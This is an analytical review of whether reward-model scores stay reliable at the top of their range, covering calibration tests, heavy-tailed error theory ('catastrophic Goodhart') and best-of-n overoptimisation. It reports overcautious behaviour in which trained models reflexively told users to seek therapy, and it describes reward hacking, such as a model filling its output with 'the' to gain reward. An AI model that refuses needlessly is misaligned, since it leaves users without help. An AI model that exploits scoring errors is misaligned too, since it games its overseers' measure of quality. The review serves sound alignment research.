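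None of these accuracy figures shows that the scores were miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model is less accurate on pairs with smaller score gaps, and it predicts lower accuracy on them. Such a model would be 74% accurate if every pair had a gap of 1.05 points and 67% accurate if every pair had a gap of 0.71, so it would show the same fall if the later pairs were about a third closer together. To detect miscalibration, we would need to compare the accuracy in each batch with the average probability the model gave that people would prefer the higher-scoring response.

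Bai and colleagues listed three possible causes for the fall at higher thresholds, and noted that their test combines all three. First, good responses may be harder to tell apart, and doing so may take a more capable reward model. Second, the data contain few very good responses to learn from. Third, two responses that both score above a high threshold tend to have closer scores than a random pair.

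The third cause alone can produce a large fall. Suppose response quality follows a bell curve, and each score is the response's quality plus an independent, bell-shaped error with the same spread. This reward model would order 75% of random pairs correctly, but only about 62% of pairs from the top tenth of scores and about 59% from the top hundredth. Yet its errors are no larger at the top than elsewhere, and a score gap of a given size is equally reliable at every level. We should therefore expect a falling threshold curve even from a reward model that doesn't deteriorate at high scores.

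The helpfulness reward model for Meta's Llama 2 chat models agreed with human annotators less often when the annotators saw less difference between the two responses. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, asked annotators how much better the chosen response was. On the helpfulness test set, the reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of the pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" or unsure. The share of near-ties rose sharply as Meta trained better chat models and used them to produce the pairs. A reward model tested on successive batches would therefore have appeared to get worse even if its accuracy on equally close pairs had stayed the same.

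### How to separate the three causes

Researchers could remove the effect of close scores by comparing pairs with the same score gap at different score levels. If people choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time when the scores are 1 and 3, and also when they are 7 and 9, then the closeness of high scores explains the whole fall in agreement. If the rate is lower for 7 and 9, the scores are less reliable near the top. With about 225 pairs, a true rate of 80% would be roughly three standard errors below a predicted 88%, so a study with that many pairs for each combination of five gap sizes and three score levels would need fewer than 3,500 pairs.

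High-scoring pairs with a large gap between their scores are hard to find. In the bell-curve example, 48% of random pairs have scores more than one standard deviation apart, but only 9% of pairs from the top tenth do. Most high-scoring pairs in a random test set would therefore have small gaps, and a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one make similar predictions when gaps are small. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to score many responses and pick out high-scoring pairs with large gaps.

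To find out whether good responses are inherently harder to compare, several people would need to judge each pair. If people split 67 to 33 on every pair, two people will agree on only 56% of the pairs, and the highest accuracy any reward model can reach in predicting one person's choice is 67%. If people agree much more than 56% of the time, a reward model with 67% accuracy is missing differences that people can see. Testing larger reward models on the same pairs would show whether a more capable model can detect those differences.

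In some pairs, neither response may be better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) splits a reward model's accuracy into discriminative ability, which is how well it scores the better response higher when there is one, and specificity, which is how well it avoids scoring equally good responses differently. If ties are more common among high-scoring pairs, people who are forced to choose will pick at random more often, which lowers measured accuracy. Scoring tied responses differently would not harm a user, who gets an equally good answer either way, but reinforcement learning would still push the language model towards whatever happened to raise the score.

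Testing whether scarce data reduces accuracy at high scores requires a training experiment. Researchers could train two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons, one with only ordinary pairs and the other with some pairs of strong responses, and test both on the same high-scoring pairs. They should use a third reward model to select the test pairs, because responses chosen for their high scores under one model are likely to include some that it scored too high. Bai and colleagues compared training sets of equal size with and without data from stronger models, but they measured the effect on the language models trained afterwards, not on the reward models' accuracy at high scores.

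### What happened when training raised the scores

Bai and colleagues used two methods to check whether scores still meant the same thing once reinforcement learning had pushed them up.

The other method needed no new human judgements. The authors split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its responses with the second. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, when the first reward model began to give a higher average score than the second. They repeated the experiment with seven sizes of language model and reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The scores eventually diverged in every case, though larger reward models were more robust to this.

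We can split each reward model's error into two parts. One comes from the particular comparisons in its half of the data, and the other is common to both halves, such as a preference for confident answers that most crowdworkers shared. Training against the first model exploits both parts, but the second model's scores can reveal only the error specific to the first model's half. The divergence between the two models' scores is therefore likely to understate the total error, and Bai and colleagues cautioned that their two models might fail in similar ways. The experiment also limited responses to 32 tokens, or a couple of sentences, which left less room for padding and other tricks than a normal reply would.

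In the more expensive method, crowdworkers chatted with two versions of the language model at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of one point in reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a predicted win rate of 73%, so they could compare the predicted improvement during training with the improvement that people saw. Crowdworkers preferred the trained models to the starting model by a wide margin, but by considerably less than their scores implied.

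Much of this excess came from the mismatch in prompts, and little came from the chaining problem. The predicted improvement came from held-out prompts, on which the language model wrote a single reply to a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the two competing models had written every earlier reply. When Bai and colleagues scored the replies that the crowdworkers saw, much of the excess disappeared. Most of what remained came from the reward model ranking replies differently than people did.

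A rising score can overstate progress even when the reward model is calibrated, because the developer may average scores over conversations unlike the ones people will have. If the scores imply a 2-point improvement on the training prompts, the predicted win rate is 88%. If the improvement on real conversations is only 1 point, people will prefer the new model 73% of the time, even though the reward model may have judged every reply correctly. So not all of the gap between the predicted and actual win rates is evidence that high scores are wrong.

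The clearest failure was in harmlessness. In the early experiment where scores on provocative prompts reached the upper tail of the comparison data, the replies had become exaggerated. Whenever users expressed any displeasure, many of the trained models told them to seek therapy or professional help, which made the models much less useful.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they collected the data. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies. The comparisons therefore included many replies to avoid but few skilful replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to change the person's mind. A flat refusal was enough to earn a very high harmlessness score because it was unlikely to do harm, and the reward model had little basis for preferring a thoughtful refusal to a formulaic one. They partly fixed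 the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They described the formulaic refusals but didn't measure how often people would have rejected them.

On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was 86% accurate, but it was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, it scored a polished but misleading answer well above an admission of ignorance. The worst case was an explanation of American presidential elections that gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The sample is small, but it suggests that a high score could mislead when a response is fluent and contains errors a crowdworker wouldn't check.

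### Evidence that high scores still carry information

The same paper also contains evidence in favour of high scores. Bai and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64 samples from a language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and crowdworkers' ratings rose with each increase in the number of samples. The best of 16 samples scores higher than about 94% of that model's responses on average, and people still preferred the best of 64.

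This result concerns how responses to the same prompt rank against each other, so the winners could still score well below what later training achieved. Some winners may also be worse than the responses they beat, because the ratings show only an average improvement. Still, the result is evidence that a reward model's preferences don't become noise as soon as both responses are good.

In Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate the quality of each response on an absolute scale from 1 to 7. The average reward model score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety. The researchers concluded that the reward models were well calibrated with human preferences overall, and that developers could use the scores to assess single responses even though the models were trained on pairs.

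"Calibrated" is used more loosely here than to mean that predicted choice rates match actual ones. The Llama 2 reward models were trained with a modified loss that required a larger score gap when annotators felt strongly, by up to 3 points in one version, so the logistic function does not directly convert a gap in their scores into a probability. The modification also pushed scores towards two extremes. The Llama 2 paper suggested more work on calibration in future, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of scores.

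The plot also averages the scores of responses with a given rating, whereas a developer selecting responses by score needs to know the ratings of those with high scores. The two can differ greatly when scores vary a lot among responses with the same rating. The plot shows this variation as a band of one standard deviation on either side of the average. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 3 among responses rated 7 and 2 among responses rated 4, and that ten times as many responses are rated 4. The average score rises with the rating, yet about 59% of the responses that score above 4 are rated only 4.

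The annotators' ratings are uncertain too. In the same project, agreement between raters on a seven-point helpfulness task ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest when the chat models being compared were about equally good. Some of the spread in scores at a given rating may therefore be noise in the rating.

To guard against over-optimisation, Touvron and colleagues also scored their chat models with a second reward model trained on a range of public datasets. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they saw no divergence between the two reward models' scores, and they suggested that regular updates with fresh data might have prevented it. Their conditions were also milder, since they stopped each reinforcement learning run after 200 to 400 iterations and had more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in 14 batches as the chat models improved.

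There was still some sign that the Llama 2 reward models exaggerated the chat models' advantage over ChatGPT. The chat models won more often when these reward models were the judges than when GPT-4 was, although GPT-4 still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which gives it a win rate of about 53% when ties are excluded. Humans favored the chat models less than either of the other judges did, though the difference in prompts makes the figures hard to compare exactly.

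### Calibration tests from 2026

Calibration has received more attention recently, but the tests described here mostly measure it over whole benchmarks. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined reward models on RewardBench 2. In most of that benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). Thies and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to four options, so that the probability of response i being the best is

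e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

The appendix prints this formula without the exponentials. That version could give negative probabilities, so the results make sense only if the calculation included the exponentials.

Thies and colleagues pooled the predictions for all four responses to every prompt, sorted them into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in those last two areas because a small slip in a proof or an instruction can make the whole response wrong.

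This test cannot isolate high scores, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between the four scores. Four excellent responses get the same probabilities as four poor ones with the same gaps. Pooling also makes it easier to achieve a low expected calibration error (ECE). A reward model that gave all four responses equal scores would predict 25% each time and be right 25% of the time, so its ECE would be zero.

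The benchmark's "Ties" subset comes closer to the question because it tests how a reward model scores several correct answers to the same prompt. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the spread among correct answers smaller than the margin between correct and incorrect ones. Thies and colleagues left this subset out because it doesn't fit the format of one correct answer in four.

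Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on what users wrote next in real conversations with chatbots. A language model rated the satisfaction shown in these follow-up messages, and the reward model learned to predict the rating, from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Peng and colleagues used half of a standard test set to fit a logistic curve that converts score gaps into probabilities, and the other half to measure calibration. The expected calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model.

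They also measured the reward model's accuracy after excluding pairs with close scores. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2 left about half the data and raised accuracy to 87%, from 77 or 78% on all pairs, depending on the model's size. Larger gaps were therefore more reliable, as expected. But this threshold applies to the gap between the scores, whereas the one in Bai and colleagues' test applies to the level of both scores.

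Because this reward model's scale is bounded, two responses that both score above 3.5 can differ by at most half a point, and scores cannot grow without limit as they can with the Bradley-Terry loss. Data near the top is still scarce. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, only about 1% contained positive feedback, while 17% contained negative feedback. Peng and colleagues added some positive examples by treating engaged follow-up questions and the replies between two satisfied messages as signs of quality. In a test with 948 conversations, their reward model was better than conventional ones at separating well-received from badly received responses across different prompts, but this test too compared good responses with bad ones.

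*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test with clearer extremes. Experts picked 100 good responses and 100 bad ones, and a reward model scored them from 1 to 9. It generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5. After further training, it scored most of the good ones between 7 and 9. A score of 8 from this model is therefore evidence that a response is good, but the test doesn't show whether a response scored 9 is better than one scored 7, because nobody compared the good responses with one another.

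Judges that appear equally confident can also differ in calibration. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compared the score gaps of language models acting as judges with votes from LMArena, a public site where people choose between chatbots' answers. Most judges were close to calibrated once each had its own fitted scale. One judge gave widely separated scores but agreed with the votes only 60.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the group, so its wide gaps were weaker evidence than their size suggested.

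*Chasing the Tail* reports accuracy separately for strong and weak responses, but its scores are based on written rubrics, and it uses a language model in place of human judges. Its strong responses are also those written by a more capable language model, regardless of their scores. It therefore tests accuracy on strong responses in general, not in the high-score range of a reward model trained on comparisons.

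In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the related question of whether a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts how well it guides training. Their judges were language models that read two stories and wrote which was better, so they produced verdicts instead of scores. They trained the reference, a larger judge of the same kind, on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of votes on held-out pairs. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before answering, and others answered at once.

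The judges that reasoned were more accurate than those that answered at once on a fixed set of human-written stories, at every size. But in training language models to write stories, the judges that answered at once led to a higher peak rating from the reference judge in seven of eight comparisons. More training could also make a judge worse for this purpose. In one experiment, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

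Raychev and colleagues offer no firm explanation, but their results fit a judge that does well on familiar pairs and less well on the responses that training produces. The stories near the peak could be odd in ways that the judge's accuracy on human writing would not reveal. In one run with a judge that answered at once, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The reference judge may have been wrong about such stories too, since people had voted only on the Reddit originals. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of judge, in 42 of 80 cases it preferred those from the judges that answered at once, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

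## What does the distribution of scores reveal about the top?

People have compared few pairs of very high-scoring responses, but a reward model can score thousands of responses cheaply. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence about the top in the distribution of the scores themselves. They usually start by writing a response's score as

U = V + X,

where V is its true quality, measured on the same scale, and X is the reward model's error. A very high U may come from high quality, a large error or some of each, and the distributions of V and X determine which is most likely.

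### When errors follow a bell curve

Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the reward model from the previous section that ordered 75% of random pairs correctly. Quality and error contribute equally to a high score on average, so

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The highest-scoring of 10,000 responses then has an average score of about 5.4 but an average quality of only about 2.7. If we could select by true quality instead, the average quality would be 3.85. The highest-scoring response is still better than about 99.6% of the others.

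If the error has variance σ² instead of 1, the expected quality is u/(1 + σ²). When the standard deviation of the error is twice that of quality, expected quality is only a fifth of the score. But expected quality still rises in proportion to the score, so a developer who knew σ could correct the exaggeration by dividing every score by 1 + σ².

### When errors have heavy tails

This correction fails if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

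e^(tx)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, the lognormal distribution and Student's t distribution have heavy tails, while the normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

Two cases illustrate the difference. In both, quality is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 1.73. The error is normal in one case and follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom in the other.

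| Score | Expected quality with normal error | Expected quality with t-distributed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 4, the two reward models are almost equally informative about quality. At 20, the model with heavy-tailed (t-distributed) errors gives almost no information about it. That model also produces high scores far more often. About one in a thousand of its responses scores above 10, compared with one in 3.5 million for the model with normal errors.

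A score can be treated as the sum of a response's quality and an error. If both are standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the error instead has a heavy tail, the most likely explanation for an extreme score is a very large error on a response of ordinary quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for responses that score above a threshold t. They assume that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite mean, and that the tail of quality is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. They also need the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. It means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed a very high value as one error alone. Under these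 assumptions (their Theorem 5),

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so the highest-scoring responses are no better than average. The proof relies on how flat the error's tail is. A response that is two points better than another needs an error of only t − 2 to reach the threshold, but when t is large, an error of t − 2 is hardly more likely than an error of t. Passing the threshold therefore barely favours the better response. The rest of the proof shows that responses of extreme quality are too rare to change the average.

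Their Theorem 6 gives the opposite result for sufficiently light tails. Suppose the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, falls to zero as t grows, and quality has a finite mean but no upper limit. If error and quality are again independent, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. Each extra point of quality reduces the error needed to pass by a point, which makes passing overwhelmingly more likely at high thresholds.

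Normal errors satisfy this condition, but exponential ones don't, because their ratio stays constant. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out this intermediate case when quality has an upper limit. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with a quality of 1, and half are incorrect, with a quality of 0. Suppose also that the error follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which falls off exponentially on both sides. Any score above 1 then multiplies the odds of a correct response by e, so 73% of such responses are correct, whether they score 2 or 200. With normal errors, the share would approach 100% as scores rise, and with heavy-tailed errors it would return to 50%.

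Kwa and colleagues also simulated selection from up to 65,536 samples, in most cases setting the standard deviation of quality to twice that of the error. With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first and later fell, usually after a few hundred to a thousand samples. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never helped much.

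### What a KL penalty can prevent

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning can't reliably limit the harm from scoring errors if the scores have a heavy tail. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an average as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original as small as we like (Theorem 1).

The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, without otherwise changing the distribution's shape on either side of t. The average score rises by at least about c, because scores above t now have probability c/t. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

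Suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 15 points, but the distribution of responses diverges from the original by only 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence produced by taking the best of two samples. The other 999 responses come from almost the same distribution as before, so average quality can hardly have improved. If the probability of a score above x were instead e^(−x), raising the average by about 10 points would take about 10 nats.

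For light-tailed distributions, limiting KL divergence limits the average, which returns to its original value as the divergence shrinks to zero (Theorem 2). This applies to both quality and scores. If quality is light-tailed but errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its quality stays no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their argument doesn't require quality and error to be independent, and they extend it to models that write text one token at a time.

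These results show that such language models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case quality could improve. The penalised objective still has no best solution when scores have a heavy tail, because the tilted distribution from the first section gives each response a weight proportional to exp(r/β), and these weights then add up to infinity for every β.

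To check whether training can fail in this way, they treated the score of a reward model based on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, as true quality and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a language model on the total, adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5 nats. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the rewards passed a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, and many developers do clip them.

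The penalty is far more useful when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The tilt then splits into two factors, exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so it raises quality just as it would without the error. If both are standard normal and β = 0.1, the optimum has an average quality of 10 and an average score of 20. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 states that expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, if quality is unbounded and both tails are light. The theorem's wording also covers exponential tails, but for those the optimum no longer exists once β is small enough, so the conclusion is safe only for lighter tails, such as the normal.

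### When errors depend on quality

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. In Bai and colleagues' test, for instance, polished but misleading answers scored high because the reward model failed to detect what was wrong with them. If large scoring errors occur mainly on poor or mediocre responses, a light tail no longer guarantees that the highest scores go to good responses.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others have no error. Responses of quality 10 are so rare that a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error. As the score rises, expected quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the responses with errors, those with a quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach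 a high score. Their point still holds, since expected quality levels off however high the score goes.

Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the quality of the response, an extremely high score indicates a response from the quality level with the widest errors. If that is the worst level, the highest-scoring responses are the worst ones. In their simulations, one reward model whose errors were widest at low quality ordered 83% of pairs correctly, yet picking its top-scoring response eventually gave worse results as the number of samples grew.

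The same thing can happen when responses are either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate normal distributions. If correct answers have a higher average score but incorrect ones have a wider spread, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones at high enough scores, even though both distributions have light tails. Suppose half of all answers are correct, their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. An answer that scores 3 is then correct 72% of the time, but one that scores 6 is correct only 17% of the time.

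Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, although the reward models Kwa's team tested seem to have light tails.

### Measuring the tail of real scores

Kwa and colleagues measured how heavy the tails of the scores were for two open reward models from 2023, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences that a Llama 7B chat model had written after five random starting tokens.

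They examined the results with quantile plots and the Hill estimator. A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with those expected from a reference distribution. The points form a straight line if the scores follow that distribution, and curve upwards at the top end if the highest scores are more extreme than expected. The Hill estimator divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^a, the average stays near 1/a over a range of k. If the tail is light, the average keeps drifting as k changes.

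| Reward model | Text scored | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | random tokens | approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | text written by Llama | approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side |
| Starling 7B-alpha | random tokens | heavier-tailed than normal, otherwise ambiguous |

In the ambiguous case, the plot against an exponential distribution had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. If the estimate were stable at 0.20, scores twice as high would be 32 times rarer. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to text written by Llama, because a language model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens. They concluded that the tails appeared light. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found no sign of the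 extreme rewards that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

The Hill estimator is awkward here because it depends on ratios between scores. Adding 10 points to every score lowers the estimate without changing any preference.

Tail estimates also need a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 in tail index (the quantity the Hill estimator measures) between two samples takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold in each. If the threshold marks the top 5%, each sample needs about 31,400 scores. In a pilot study of toxicity scores with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found an apparent difference of 0.28 between two conditions, which shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

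The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' samples contained 1,500 and 800 scores, enough to detect a very heavy tail but not a slightly heavy one. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard model of the tail or test whether its estimated shape was stable across thresholds, but finds their conclusion plausible.

### From the tail of the scores to the tail of the errors

The distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors, because researchers observe the score U, not the error X. If quality and error are independent, light-tailed scores rule out heavy-tailed errors, since a heavy tail in X would produce a heavy tail in U. If they are dependent, heavy tails in quality and error could cancel out, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. More importantly, the examples above show that even light-tailed errors can make the top scores unreliable when the errors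 depend on quality.

A sample of n responses also gives no information about events much rarer than one in n. If one response in a million triggers an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of containing none. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a later decline in quality, because a rare group of heavy-tailed errors could leave the observed results almost unchanged and still determine which responses a large enough search selects. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it moves the language model towards responses that the original sample would almost never include.

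A language model with a limited response length can write only finitely many responses, so its reward scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a tail heavy in practice if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

Tests of this kind on newer reward models have been less direct. Yano and colleagues used six reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2 to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For one language model on one mathematics benchmark, they found that standard extreme-value distributions fitted the scores reasonably well. These distributions can have heavy, light or bounded tails, so a good fit for the group as a whole doesn't show which kind of tail the scores have.

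Their comparison of right and wrong answers is more informative. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out, with one of the four Skywork reward models as the main exception. If the scores are close to normally distributed, this wider spread means that wrong answers will outnumber right ones at high enough scores. That conclusion depends on extrapolating two fitted bell curves, and it is weak evidence about essays or advice, where no program can check the answer.

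Some methods assume a light tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) models the upper tail of the scores as normal and uses the average and spread of the top samples to predict the best score in a larger sample. The prediction may be accurate, but it can't show how much of that score reflects quality.

### Training choices and prompts also shape the scores

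The shape of the distribution depends on the training loss as well as on the responses. The modified loss that Touvron and colleagues used for Llama 2 was

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where m is the margin. In the version with the largest margins, it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. A smaller version used a third of these values.

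The margin keeps pushing scores apart after the ordinary loss has nearly stopped. If the chosen response already leads by 3 points, the gradient on the score gap has a magnitude of σ(−3), or about 0.05, under the ordinary loss, but 0.5 with a margin of 3. A histogram of the Llama 2 scores has a separate hump at each extreme, and Touvron and colleagues found that larger margins made the split more pronounced.

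Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons barely changed, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy most on pairs rated "significantly better", from 79.1% to 80.7%, and slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. These reward models had very different score distributions but ordered responses almost equally well, so a cluster of very high scores may reflect the loss rather than a group of excellent responses.

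Differences between prompts can also create a misleading tail. As Touvron and colleagues collected new batches of data, both the highest and the median scores of sampled responses fell. They attributed this to the prompts, which annotators had been asked to make harder as the project went on. The same score could therefore have been ordinary in an early batch and exceptional in a late one.

Pooling scores across prompts can make light tails look heavy. Suppose scores on every prompt are normal with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 on 90% of prompts and 3 on the rest. In the pooled data, scores above 6 are nearly 600 times as common as in a single normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. On a quantile plot, the top of the pooled scores would bend upwards, even though no prompt has a heavy tail.

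In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and found that the shape of the upper tail varied widely from prompt to prompt. Their results don't answer Kwa and colleagues' question, because they rescaled scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy if many responses scored close to the maximum. They also warn that their estimate of the tail's shape is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that several peaks in the distribution can distort it, which would be a problem for reward models trained with a large margin.

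### Why percentiles are safer to read

A response's percentile among the base model's responses to the same prompt avoids several of these problems. It doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the scores. The tail shape of the raw scores can change even when the responses keep the same order. For example, replacing every normally distributed score r with e^r makes the distribution lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed.

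Percentiles are also all that best-of-n uses. Gui and colleagues write Q(u) for the average quality of responses at percentile u, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The expected quality of the best of n is then

∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor n·u^(n−1) is the density of the winner's position from the first section. At n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile, so the result depends heavily on Q in that narrow range.

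A percentile is still only a rank among samples, and the top sample for a problem that the base model can't solve is probably wrong. Responses produced by reinforcement learning may also score above every sample, and percentiles can't distinguish between those that do. Estimating percentiles also requires many samples for each prompt. With 1,000 samples, the estimated rank of a response at the 99th percentile has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

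To learn whether a high percentile indicates quality, researchers need to check the responses. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as responses overall. The six exceptions all involved writing short Python programs.

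The researchers also checked the highest-scoring 1% of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. These answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average for one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, and 8.4 points more often for a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters. When the researchers gave the Tulu model only the answers, its top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. This did not happen when they hid the questions but kept the usual chat format, so the unfamiliar format may have been partly responsible.

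Gui and colleagues then tested whether the shape of the score distribution could predict when sampling fewer responses would have improved the results, without checking whether responses were correct. The spread of scores in the upper tail predicted this no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.36, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses, measured on separate prompts, was an almost perfect predictor, with an AUC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.97.

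## What happens to quality when the top score is chosen from more and more responses?

As the number of responses grows, the top score rises, but the reward model's training data contains fewer and fewer responses comparable to the top-scoring one. The quality of the top-scoring response may keep improving, level off or get worse. To find out which, researchers increase the number of responses and judge the top-scoring ones by something other than the score used to select them.

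### How gold reward changes with n

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully, using their gold reward as the standard of quality. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters generated n responses to each general instruction, and the best was selected using the smaller reward models trained on the gold reward's labels. The researchers also trained the base model against these reward models with reinforcement learning. With both methods, the reward model's own score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

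Two short formulas fitted the average gold reward R well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and the base model's average gold reward is set to zero, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d).

The constant α reflects how fast gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further selection reduces the gain. The square root is a natural unit because the best of n normally distributed scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which is close to √2·d when n is large.

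The researchers found the formulas by trying out curves on the data, rather than by deriving them from a theory of how reward models fail. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results for n up to 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

We can write the best-of-n formula as αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward, but that is the value of d at the peak.) Gao and colleagues plot α and β without printing their values, so the following table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

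| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
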